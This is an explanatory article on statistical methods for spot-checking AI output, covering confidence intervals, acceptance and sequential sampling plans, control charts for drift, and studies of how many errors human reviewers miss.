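| Expected error rate | Margin, in percentage points | Very large batch | Batch of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | ±1 | 753 | 548 |
| 5% | ±3 | 203 | 185 |
| 5% | ±2 | 457 | 372 |
| 5% | ±1 | 1,825 | 955 |
| 10% | ±3 | 385 | 323 |
| 10% | ±2 | 865 | 604 |

In a very large batch, halving the margin takes a sample about four times as large. The formula has the same weakness as the one it comes from, but it is good enough for planning when the sample is expected to contain about two dozen errors. If the editor checks 457 items and 23 are wrong, Wilson's interval is 3.4% to 7.4%, which is close to the plan.

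A margin of 2 percentage points is precise for an error rate of 20% but nearly useless for a rate of 1%. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) argues for setting the margin relative to the size of the rate. To estimate a rate to within half its own value, the formula requires about 292 items if the rate is 5%, and 1,522 if it is 1%. In both cases the sample should contain about 15 errors. As a rule of thumb, relative precision depends on how many errors the sample is likely to contain, and estimating a rate to within a fifth of its true value takes about 100 errors.

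### When the size of the batch matters

Wilson's formula and the ordinary exact method assume an infinitely large batch, which makes almost no difference for a sample of 50 from 2,000. Klie and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that this simplification is acceptable when the sample is less than a tenth of the batch.

Beyond that, it's better to use the *hypergeometric distribution*, which gives the exact chances for drawing from a fixed batch without putting anything back. If *D* of the *N* items are bad, the chance that a sample of *n* contains exactly *k* bad ones is

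C(*D*, *k*) × C(*N* − *D*, *n* − *k*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Suppose the editor checks 100 summaries in a batch of 200 and finds no errors. The formula for an endless batch gives an upper limit of 3%, or about six bad summaries. But if five were bad, the chance that all five would be in the unread half is only 3%, so the editor can rule out five or more. The limit is four, or 2%.

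The difference is greatest for very strict limits. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean checks in an endless batch but 1,553 in the editor's batch of 2,000, where a rate below 0.1% means at most one bad summary. For a limit of 1%, the number falls only from 299 to 277.

This adjustment is right only for estimating the error rate of the batch itself. If the editor reads all 2,000 summaries and finds 40 wrong, the batch's error rate is 2%, with no sampling uncertainty. But if the editor wants to estimate the AI's error rate on similar documents next month, the 2,000 summaries are themselves a sample, and the 95% interval is 1.5% to 2.7%.

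### A published check, recalculated

*OmniCoT* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of questions about 360-degree images, with answers and step-by-step reasoning largely written by AI. The researchers required the set to be 95% accurate. To test this, they drew 348 of the 20,560 question-answer pairs at random and had four people check each one. Ten were wrong, an error rate of 2.87%.

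They used the textbook formula, which gives an error rate of 1.12% to 4.63%, and concluded that accuracy was at least 95.37% and met the requirement. They ignored the batch size, which was fine because the sample was only 1.7% of the batch. For the same ten errors, Wilson's interval is 1.6% to 5.2% and the exact interval is 1.4% to 5.2%. Both upper ends are just over 5%, so by either interval the sample doesn't quite establish 95% accuracy.

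A one-sided limit would support the conclusion, because the exact method gives an upper limit of 4.8% with 95% confidence. Such a limit is a fair choice when the only question is whether the rate is low enough, but He and colleagues reported a two-sided interval. The result is so close to the requirement that the conclusion depends on which of the two is used, and they should have made that choice before checking.

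They then checked the reasoning for the 338 pairs whose answers were right and found five more errors. The textbook formula gives an interval of 0.19% to 2.77%, and Wilson's gives 0.6% to 3.4%, both below 5%. But these figures leave out the ten pairs whose answers were wrong. Someone who wants both the answer and the reasoning to be correct would count 15 failures in 348, or 4.3%, with a Wilson interval of 2.6% to 7.0%, so by that definition the set may well miss the requirement.

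The published results also break the errors down by type of question. One type had three errors in 48 questions and another had none in 68, but this difference could be due to chance. If three errors fell at random among those 116 questions, all three would land in the group of 48 about 7% of the time. A gap of this size is even less surprising because these are the worst and best of six types.

### Telling 3% from 5%

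Comparing two error rates takes far more checking than estimating one, because both estimates are uncertain and the difference between them is usually small. Suppose one AI gets 3% of summaries wrong and another gets 5%. The usual planning formula for the number of items to check from each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Here the result is 7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,500 summaries from each AI. A 90% chance of detecting the difference would require about 2,000 from each.

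With only 200 items from each AI, the editor would typically find six errors from one and ten from the other. The difference is 2 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 6, so either AI could be better. Samples of this size have only about a 17% chance of detecting the real difference. Someone who compares two products on 200 items each and reports "no significant difference" has therefore learned very little about whether their error rates differ.

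The editor could check fewer documents by giving both AIs the same ones. Both systems tend to fail on hard documents, and those shared errors cancel out in the comparison. Suppose both AIs fail on 2% of documents, only the first fails on another 1%, and only the second fails on another 3%. The error rates are still 3% and 5%, but the editor now needs only about 780 documents. The sample would be no smaller if the two AIs never failed on the same document. Reading each original once for two summaries also saves time.

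Bowyer and colleagues found that, in small tests, the textbook formula's intervals for the difference between two models also missed the true difference far too often. They recommend a Bayesian calculation that draws 2,000 values from each model's beta distribution, subtracts one set from the other, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The same draws give the probability that one model is better. If one AI makes six errors in 200 items and another makes ten in 200, the probability that the first has the lower true error rate is about 84%. That is useful if the editor has to pick one today and the two cost the same, but it wouldn't justify an expensive switch.

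### Common misreadings of the interval

The 95% describes how often, over many samples, the method produces an interval that contains the true rate. The most common mistake is to say that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying between 0.4% and 10.5%, when this particular interval either contains it or doesn't. A Bayesian interval does allow the probability statement, but only for someone who accepts the prior. The difference matters when there is other evidence. If the last ten checks of the same AI all put its error rate near 1%, a rate of 9% is much less likely than the new interval alone would suggest.

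When the bell curve is a fair approximation, only about 83% of repeat estimates from samples of the same size fall inside the first estimate's 95% interval. Klie and colleagues describe the margin of error as if 95% would. The share is lower because both estimates are off by some random amount, so they typically differ by √2 times the standard error. An editor who finds a new estimate outside last month's interval shouldn't assume that the AI has changed.

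The rates inside the interval aren't all equally plausible. A true rate of 2% would produce exactly one error in 50 about 37% of the time, and a true rate of 10% would do so about 3% of the time. Both rates are inside the interval, but the sample result is about 13 times as likely at 2% as at 10%.

Two error rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, though people often assume otherwise. The right test is whether the interval for the difference between the rates includes zero. Suppose one AI makes 36 errors in 1,200 summaries and another makes 60 in 1,200. Their Wilson intervals overlap slightly, at 2.2% to 4.1% and 3.9% to 6.4%. But the interval for the difference runs from 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points, so the second AI is very probably worse.

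A narrow interval can still be far from the true error rate, because the calculation accounts only for chance variation in sampling, not for a biased sample or errors that reviewers missed.

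## Accepting, rejecting and rechecking batches

An editor can decide whether to use a batch without knowing its error rate precisely. In *acceptance sampling*, the editor checks a set number of items, accepts the batch if no more than a stated number are wrong, and otherwise rejects it.

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed acceptance sampling at Bell Telephone Laboratories and published their tables in 1940, according to Vandenbemden's *Brief History of ANSI/ASQ Z1.4* (2024). NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains that the US military used it for bullets during the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have left none to use. The military's rules became a standard that industry also adopted. The last edition, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), covers data, records and administrative work as well as goods.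 The military cancelled it in 1995, but two similar standards are still in use, ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 in the United States and ISO 2859-1 internationally.

### Finding a plan

The editor first chooses a *good rate* of errors, at which a batch should nearly always pass, and a *bad rate*, at which it should seldom pass. The chance of rejecting a batch at the good rate is the *producer's risk*, and the chance of accepting one at the bad rate is the *consumer's risk*. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives 5% and 10% as the usual values for these risks. A plan that meets them consists of a sample size *n* and an *acceptance number* *c*, the most errors the sample can contain if the batch is to pass.

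Suppose the editor wants to accept batches with 1% of summaries wrong at least 95% of the time, and batches with 5% wrong at most 10% of the time. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of acceptance is the chance of finding *c* errors or fewer:

P(accept) = the sum, for *k* from 0 to *c*, of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Klie and colleagues describe a short search for *n* and *c*, which no formula gives directly. For each value of *c*, starting at 0, the search finds the smallest sample size that keeps the consumer's risk within its limit and the largest that keeps the producer's risk within its limit. It stops when the smallest is no bigger than the largest.

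| Errors allowed (*c*) | Smallest sample that stops enough bad batches | Largest sample that passes enough good ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 5 |
| 1 | 77 | 35 |
| 2 | 105 | 82 |
| 3 | 132 | 137 |

If the editor allows no errors in the sample, they must check at least 45 summaries to reject enough bad batches, but checking more than five rejects too many good ones. Three is the smallest number of allowed errors for which one sample size meets both requirements. The editor therefore checks 132 summaries, which takes 22 hours, and accepts the batch if three or fewer are wrong.

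The chance of acceptance at each true error rate is the plan's *operating characteristic curve*. For this plan it runs as follows:

| True error rate | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 95.6% |
| 2% | 72.8% |
| 3% | 43.8% |
| 4% | 22.2% |
| 5% | 9.9% |
| 7% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 0.06% |

These figures are for a very large batch. For 2,000 summaries both risks are slightly lower.

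A batch with 3% wrong passes nearly half the time, so an editor who can't tolerate more than 3% should make 3% the bad rate and search again. The sample will be larger, because the good and bad rates are closer together and harder to tell apart. In an example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, for a batch of 500 with a good rate of 5% and a consumer's risk of 20%, lowering the bad rate from 15% to 8% raises the sample from 51 items to 226.

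How far to trust an accepted batch depends partly on how good the AI's batches usually are. If an AI gets 5% of items wrong in every batch, about one batch in ten will still pass, and every batch that passes will have 5% wrong. So a pass doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the batch is better than the bad rate.

### Stopping early

If the first 60 summaries are all correct, or six of the first 20 are wrong, reading the rest of the 132 seems wasteful. A *double sampling plan* splits the check into two samples so that the checker can sometimes stop after the first. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives one for a batch of 1,000, again with rates of 1% and 5%. The checker reads 88 items, accepts the batch if at most one is wrong and rejects it if four or more are. If two or three are wrong, the checker reads another 88 and accepts the batch if the two samples contain no more than four errors in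 total.

A *sequential plan* goes further and allows a decision after almost any item. The usual version comes from Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. The editor keeps a running score, which is the logarithm of how much more likely the results so far would be at the bad rate than at the good one. For 1% and 5%, each wrong summary adds ln(0.05 ÷ 0.01), or 1.61, and each correct one subtracts 0.041. With a producer's risk α and a consumer's risk β, the editor rejects the batch when the score reaches ln((1 − β) ÷ α), here 2.89, and accepts it when the score falls to ln(β ÷ (1 − α)), here −2.25. Nobody has to do these sums during the check, because they can be turned into a table beforehand:

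| Errors so far | Reject if the latest came within the first | Accept after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 55 |
| 1 | – | 95 |
| 2 | 9 | 135 |
| 3 | 49 | 175 |
| 4 | 90 | 215 |

How much work this saves depends on the batch. These are the average numbers of items checked under each plan:

| True error rate | Fixed sample | Double plan | Sequential plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 132 | about 106 | about 85 |
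| 2.5% | 132 | about 131 | about 120 |
| 5% | 132 | about 113 | about 71 |

Double and sequential plans save the most checking when the batch is clearly good or clearly bad. At an error rate of 2.5%, the results often don't clearly favour accepting or rejecting, and about a third of sequential checks run past 132 items. Klie and colleagues recommend stopping at the size of the fixed sample and using its acceptance number, with the earlier limits adjusted to suit. Both plans are also awkward if each result takes days to arrive, as with food safety tests, or if several people are reading at once.

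### Labelled data and AI output

Klie and colleagues believe they were the first to apply acceptance sampling to data annotation, the labelling of examples used to train and test AI. They report that it can cut the sample by up to 50% compared with estimating the error rate. Most of that saving comes from the sequential plan. In one test they used IMDB, a collection of film reviews in which 2.01% of the labels were wrong, with a good rate of 2% and a bad rate of 5%. The sequential plan needed 155 items on average and the fixed plan needed 305. Estimating the error rate to within 2 percentage points took 501 items if they assumed a rate of 5% beforehand, but only 260 if they assumed 2%, which is fewer than the fixed plan needed. A different margin would change the comparison.

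The plans worked as intended on data with known error rates. Nearly every simulated check rejected CoNLL 2003, a set of sentences with names marked in them, where 6.42% of the sentences had an error. The results for IMDB were mixed under a stricter standard with thresholds of 1% and 3%, because its true error rate lies between the two.

Several papers from 2026 extend sequential plans to AI output. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also tests a good rate against a bad one, but uses a cheap AI judge as well as costly human reviewers. Its method, SCALE, decides for each item whether to use the AI, a person, or the AI followed by a person, and stops once the evidence is strong enough. In simulations, SCALE cost up to 39% less than using only people or only the AI, whichever was cheaper. The saving was largest when the cost of human review was moderate. To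 use SCALE, the checker must know how often the AI judge errs, which can be estimated from a pilot in which people and the AI mark the same items.

*JABER* (2026) applies sequential decisions to single labels instead of batches. After each new judgement, the platform can accept the label, ask another reviewer to inspect it, get a fresh label or send it for a final ruling.

Tests of AI agents are harder to handle because they often run the same task many times. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that five attempts at one booking tend to succeed or fail together. When the researchers applied standard corrections for this clustering, they could certify almost nothing with a realistic number of tasks.

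### After a batch fails

The safest response to a rejection is to check every item in the batch and correct the errors. If the editor always does this, and also corrects the errors found in samples that pass, there is a limit to how bad the work can be on average when it reaches the client. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives the formulas. For a batch of *N* items with error rate *p*, the average share still wrong is P(accept) × *p* × (*N* − *n*) ÷ *N*, and the average number of items read is *n* + (1 − P(accept)) × (*N* − *n*). For the editor's plan and batches of 2,000, they give:

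| AI's error rate | Wrong when the work reaches the client | Items read per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 215 |
| 2% | 1.4% | 640 |
| 3% | 1.2% | 1,181 |
| 5% | 0.5% | 1,815 |
| 10% | under 0.01% | 1,999 |

The client gets the worst work, on average about 1.4% wrong, when the AI's error rate is a little above 2%. A better AI makes fewer errors, and a worse one's batches usually fail the spot check and get a full check. The 1.4% figure is correct only if the full check finds every error. Individual batches can also be much worse than the average, because a batch with 5% wrong that passes the spot check still has nearly 5% wrong.

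The last column shows when sampling is worthwhile. ASTM, a standards organisation, notes that sampling saves work only if the batches are good enough to pass. At a 5% error rate, the editor would read nine tenths of the work anyway, and might as well read all of it without sampling first.

The editor can find the cause of the errors and have the AI redo the work instead of correcting the batch by hand. If the four wrong summaries all missed a table, better instructions might fix all the others with the same problem. The corrected output is a new batch and needs a new random sample. Rechecking the same 132 summaries would be misleading, because the editor wrote the new instructions after seeing their errors.

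### Sampling until the batch passes

An editor under pressure may draw another sample from a rejected batch and hope for a better result. Suppose a bad batch has a 10% chance of passing each time. Its chance of passing at least once is 19% in two tries, 41% in five and 65% in ten. An editor who keeps drawing will eventually pass almost any batch, and will have a genuine random sample on file that met the standard.

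A milder version is to change plans partway through. Each row of the search table above keeps the consumer's risk to 10% on its own, but an editor might combine them, accepting the batch after 45 items if there are no errors, or after 77, 105 or 132 if there are at most one, two or three. A batch with 5% wrong would then have about a 20% chance of passing, twice what the editor intended. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, warn of the same problem with any test designed for a fixed sample. A proper sequential plan avoids it because its limits allow for repeated checks.

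Retesting a failed batch can be legitimate if the rules are strict. *MIL-PRF-19500P*, a US military specification for semiconductors, lets a supplier resubmit a failed batch only once. The supplier must first show that screening can remove the defect, and must screen the whole batch again. The new sample is double the usual size, and the batch is rejected after a single further failure. The editor could similarly resample a failed batch only after the AI has redone it or somebody has checked all of it.

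### How auditors do it

Auditors use much the same arithmetic to test *controls*, such as a rule that a manager must approve every payment. The *tolerable deviation rate*, which corresponds to the bad rate, is the highest share of unapproved payments at which the auditor would still rely on the rule. An auditor who tolerates 5% and accepts a 10% risk of relying on a worse control can check 45 payments and allow none to be unapproved, or check 77 and allow one, as in the editor's search table.

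The sample of 45 is small, but it puts no limit on the producer's risk. A control that fails 1% of the time has a 36% chance of showing at least one deviation in 45 payments. An auditor who expects some deviations should therefore start with a larger sample. GAO/PCIE's *Financial Audit Manual* (2001), written for audits of US government agencies, makes the extent of sampling depend partly on the number of deviations expected. It also tells auditors to consult a statistician before they continue testing a sample that already has too many deviations.

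Failing an audit control test has milder consequences than failing a batch of goods. The current edition of GAO's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2025) allows auditors to do less direct testing of accounts where they find the controls effective. If a control fails its test, they have to examine more of the figures themselves. An organisation could treat AI work the same way. If a month's sample failed, people would go back to reading the most important summaries, and the AI would keep drafting.

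### Work that keeps arriving

Many AI systems produce work every day, and the results of earlier batches then help to decide how closely to check the next one. The Department of Defense's standard has three levels of inspection and moves between them by fixed rules:

- Start with normal inspection.
- Move to tightened inspection when two batches out of five or fewer in a row have failed, and return to normal after five passes in a row.
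- Reduced inspection is an option after ten passes in a row with few errors in total, provided that production is steady. One failure ends it.
- If five batches fail under tightened inspection, stop accepting work on samples until the supplier has fixed the cause.

For batches of 2,000 and an acceptable rate of 1.5%, *Attribute Sampling Plans* lists a normal sample of 125 with up to five errors allowed. The tightened plan uses the same sample size but allows only three errors, and the reduced plan uses 50 items. A batch with 5% wrong has a 40% chance of passing normal inspection and a 12% chance of passing tightened inspection. Normal inspection is lenient because the scheme relies on the switching rules to deal with a supplier who keeps sending poor work. The standard warns against using these tables to choose a plan for a single batch without looking at the plan's curve. It also applies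 the switching rules separately to each class of defect, so an AI could be on reduced inspection for misspelt names and tightened inspection for wrong deadlines.

A small team may prefer a simpler scheme called quick switching. The checker reads 20 items from each batch and allows one error. After a rejection, the checker allows none until a batch passes.

*Control charts* help detect whether the AI's error rate has changed. Suppose the editor checks a random 50 summaries a week and the usual error rate is 2%, or one summary a week. The simplest chart plots each week's rate and raises an alarm if it is more than three standard errors above the usual rate, which here means four or more errors. It will give a false alarm about once in 56 weeks. If the true rate rises to 5%, the chart will take about four weeks on average to detect the change.

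It can easily miss a run of slightly bad weeks, because it considers each week by itself. A *CUSUM* chart, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up the excess instead. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) gives the formula

*U*ᵢ = max(0, *U*ᵢ₋₁ + *X*ᵢ − μ₀ − *K*)

where *X*ᵢ is this week's number of errors, μ₀ is the usual number and *K* is an allowance for ordinary variation. With μ₀ and *K* both set to 1, the editor adds each week's errors to the running total, subtracts two, and never lets the total fall below zero. Say the alarm goes off at three. Weeks with 3, 2, 3 and 3 errors take the total to 1, 1, 2 and 3, which sets it off, although no single week had four errors. This chart gives a false alarm about once in 167 weeks and takes about five weeks to notice a rise to 5%. For one extra week's delay, the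 editor gets a third as many false alarms.

### When the model, the prompt or the documents change

All these schemes depend on the AI and its work staying broadly the same. Under the Department of Defense's standard, each batch should be made "under essentially the same conditions", as far as is practicable. A change of model breaks that condition, and so can a new prompt or a new kind of document. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds less obvious causes of drift, including changes to the AI's document retrieval system, tools and refusal policies. After any such change, the editor should set the CUSUM total back to zero, draw a new sample and return to normal inspection, even if the last ten batches were clean.

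Some model changes happen without notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) observes that companies offering models over the internet rarely disclose version identifiers or update details. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) cites research that found ChatGPT's accuracy changed while its version label stayed the same. Regular sampling therefore has to continue even when nothing seems to have changed.

It also helps to keep a fixed *audit set*, a collection of items with known answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning it whenever the provider, model version or settings change, and pausing or going back to the old version if reliability drops materially. The editor could keep 200 documents for this. But the set gradually goes out of date as clients send other kinds of work, and people may tune the prompt to those 200 documents, so the editor would still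 need fresh random samples of current output.

Zhou and colleagues designed a sequential method, SOLD, for deciding whether an update has made a model better, worse or about the same. People mark one question at a time. If both versions give the same final answer to a question, nobody has to mark it, because it can't affect the difference in accuracy. The method uses an AI judge's predictions to help choose which of the other questions to mark.

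SOLD limits the risk of a wrong decision by treating the test as a series of bets against a claim, such as that the new version is no better. The bets start with an imaginary stake of 1. If the claim is true, they make no gain on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 40 is at most one in 40. SOLD rejects a claim only when the stake reaches 40. Up to two true claims could each lead to a wrong decision, so the total risk is at most 5%, however often somebody looks at the results and whenever they stop. SOLD needed fewer human marks than every other method that Zhou and colleagues tried on two public sets of questions.

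An AI judge may need rechecking after an update to the agent it evaluates, even if the judge hasn't changed. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on the work it evaluates, so rates measured on one agent's output don't necessarily hold for another's.

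## How many errors human reviewers miss

The editor's intervals all assume that the editor notices every bad summary in the sample, but real readers miss some. A checker's *sensitivity* is the share of real errors they catch. If the editor catches 60% of bad summaries, finding one in 50 suggests an error rate of about 3.3%, not 2%. The top of the range rises from 10.5% to about 17.5%, or 350 bad summaries in the batch of 2,000.

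Missed errors also raise the limit that can be put on the error rate when a reviewer finds no errors in a sample. If a reviewer who catches every error checks 299 summaries and finds no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If the reviewer catches only 60% of errors, that 1% limit covers only the errors they would notice, and the limit on the true rate is 1% ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7%.

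| Share of errors the reader catches | Upper limit after 299 clean checks | Clean checks needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 299 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 373 |
| 60% | 1.7% | 498 |
| 30% | 3.3% | 998 |

Checking more items can make up for missed errors only if the editor knows what share of errors the reader misses. Otherwise a larger sample just narrows the range around an estimate that is too low. Suppose 2% of a very large batch is wrong and the reader catches 60% of the errors. Reading 10,000 items will turn up about 120 errors, which gives a 95% interval of 1.0% to 1.4%, well below the true rate. The editor's smaller sample, with one error in 50 items, gave a range wide enough to include 2%.

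This arithmetic also assumes that the reader never marks a good summary wrong, which a fuller correction has to allow for.

### How many planted errors people find

Measuring sensitivity requires knowing where the errors are, so researchers often plant errors themselves. In the largest such experiment, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, three test papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method planted in it. The reviewers reported an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30% of those planted.

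Some reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported, since someone who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to list the rest. That can't be the main explanation, because the reviewers who didn't reject the papers found fewer errors. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who rejected a paper spotted it, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't reject one.

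Doctors did about as badly with AI-written drafts. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, a sensitivity of 25% to 35%. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

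Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Sensitivity depends on the work and the kind of error, so the editor can't reuse a figure from the *BMJ*.

The miss rate also depends on what counts as one item. If a reader has an independent 30% chance of noticing each error, they will miss 70% of the summaries that contain one error, but only about 34% of those that contain three. A spot-check therefore tends to catch the items with the most errors and pass those with only one. Even very bad work can get through, though. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites a study in which reviewers found an average of three out of nine planted errors, and nearly 25% of them found one or none.

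### Missing a defect while feeling sure

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded where checking fails. Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code had a *silent defect*, meaning it broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic tests. The instructions had warned everyone that passing these tests didn't guarantee correct code.

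In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

The researchers had usable results for 71 cases with a silent defect:

| What the person did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
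| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects without a targeted test, bringing the total to 28 of 71 (39%). Nearly everyone did some checking, but in 23 cases it was generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five others, the person had evidence of the defect on screen but didn't realise what it meant.

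Reviewers' confidence was almost useless for identifying unresolved defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, the person rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was more informative. People took 10.8 minutes on average when they resolved the defect and 5.8 when they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone on fixing it. An organisation will learn more from how long its reviewers took and what they tested than from asking how sure they are.

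The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of their silent defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The share resolved varied even more by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The exercises were small, the researchers chose the defects, and some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. The 39% therefore can't be used to estimate how many bugs professional reviewers miss in real software.

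### Rare errors and fading attention

Two thirds of the tasks in that experiment had something wrong with them. An editor whose AI gets 2% of summaries wrong will read about 50 good ones for each bad one, which makes it harder to stay alert.

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fatigue has a similar effect. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Checking a summary against its original takes more thought than either task, so these figures don't apply to it, but reviewers probably also miss more errors when errors are rare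 or when they have been checking for a long time.

Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint of the same effect in checking AI work. When a silent defect came right after a task where the code had visibly failed its tests, people resolved it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second situation, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. But if attention does fade after one correct result, reviewers won't stay attentive through fifty of them.

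The editor's 50 summaries take more than eight hours to review, so spreading them over several days would be sensible. Reading them in random order also helps, because otherwise all the summaries from one client might fall at the end of a long afternoon.

### Leaning on the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion may adopt it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a statement was true, whether an AI had lied and whether a plan was safe. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the committee's answer.

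Some people worked alone. Others saw the AI's three best answers in random order, each with a short reason, and chose a final answer. The researchers then split the questions by whether the AI, Anthropic's Sonnet, got them right by itself.

| Committee accuracy | Without help | With the AI's three answers |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

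Overall accuracy barely moved because people did 7.3 percentage points better on the questions the AI got right, about two thirds of the total, and 16 points worse on the rest. Offering alternatives to the AI's top answer did little to prevent that loss. On two of the eight sets of questions, the researchers looked at cases where the AI's top answer was wrong but one of its other two answers was right. Of the people who picked one of the three, only 11% on one set and 16% on the other chose the right one.

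A second kind of help gave a similar result. The AI, this time Google's Gemini, split each question into parts and filled in the answers it was sure of. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

The bottom row of the table matters most for a spot-check, because the check is supposed to count the AI's errors. Overall accuracy can be a very misleading measure of a reviewer. A reviewer who approves everything from an AI that is right 98% of the time will be 98% accurate but have a sensitivity of zero.

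The drop from 36.7% to 20.6% isn't an estimate of how many errors an editor would miss, because the people in this study were answering questions, not marking drafts. The comparison is also observational, since Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and their records don't establish random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers also sometimes classed the AI as right or wrong based on different answers from the ones people saw. Still, the drop was large and appeared with both kinds of help.

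### Why omissions escape

Omissions are harder to notice than false statements because they leave nothing on the page for a reader to doubt. *For the record* points out that finding an omission means recognising what is absent. For example, if a contract can end in three ways and the summary gives only two, the summary can still be clear, consistent and true in every sentence.

A reader who sees only the summary can notice an omission only by knowing what ought to be there. A lawyer might notice that a summary of a lease doesn't mention the rent, but wouldn't notice a missing side agreement about parking. This limits sensitivity, the share of bad summaries a reviewer catches, no matter how carefully the reviewer reads. If half of all bad summaries are bad because of an unusual omission, someone who reads only the summaries will miss at least half of the bad ones.

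People who have something to compare the text with seem to do better. In the experiment with AI-drafted replies, the physicians could see each patient's message and had professional knowledge of what a safe reply should contain. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report that these physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The gap is much larger for AI reviewers. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), they caught 71% to 86% of wrongly added entries in a list but only 10% to 15% of missing ones.

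### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure a reviewer's sensitivity is to plant errors in the work, as the experiments did. Someone other than the reviewer puts a mistake in each of a few good summaries, keeps a list of them and mixes them with the rest. The share that the reviewer catches is an estimate of sensitivity. The planted items don't count towards the AI's error rate, and someone has to remove them before the work goes to the client.

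Estimating a reviewer's sensitivity, the share of errors they catch, also requires a reasonably large sample. If the editor catches 18 of 30 planted errors, the estimate is 60%, but the Wilson interval runs from 42% to 75%. An observed error rate of 2% could then mean a true rate anywhere from 2.7% to 4.7%, before allowing for uncertainty in the 2%.

Planting two errors a week among fifty real summaries would keep them nearly as rare as real errors, though it would take 15 weeks to reach 30. Planting all 30 among fifty summaries would be no use, because the reviewer would soon start expecting them. A longer record also shows whether the reviewer catches fewer errors late in the day.

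The result depends largely on which errors are planted. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which planted 90 mistakes in research papers to test an AI checker, found that the checker caught 67% of those in formulas but 54% of those in cross-references. People's results on the coding tasks varied far more. Almost any reviewer will look good if the planted errors are misspelt names. It is better to plant the kinds of mistakes the AI makes, including omissions, in roughly the proportions it makes them. Past errors are a good source, but somebody caught all of them, so they are probably easier to spot than average and will make sensitivity look too high.

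Planting errors may also improve checking, because reviewers otherwise rarely find out what they missed. In the coding experiment, people resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing the results for their first three solutions. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and their confidence was no better calibrated than before. General training has had weaker results. Neither a face-to-face course nor a self-taught package made much difference to the number of errors the *BMJ* reviewers found. Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

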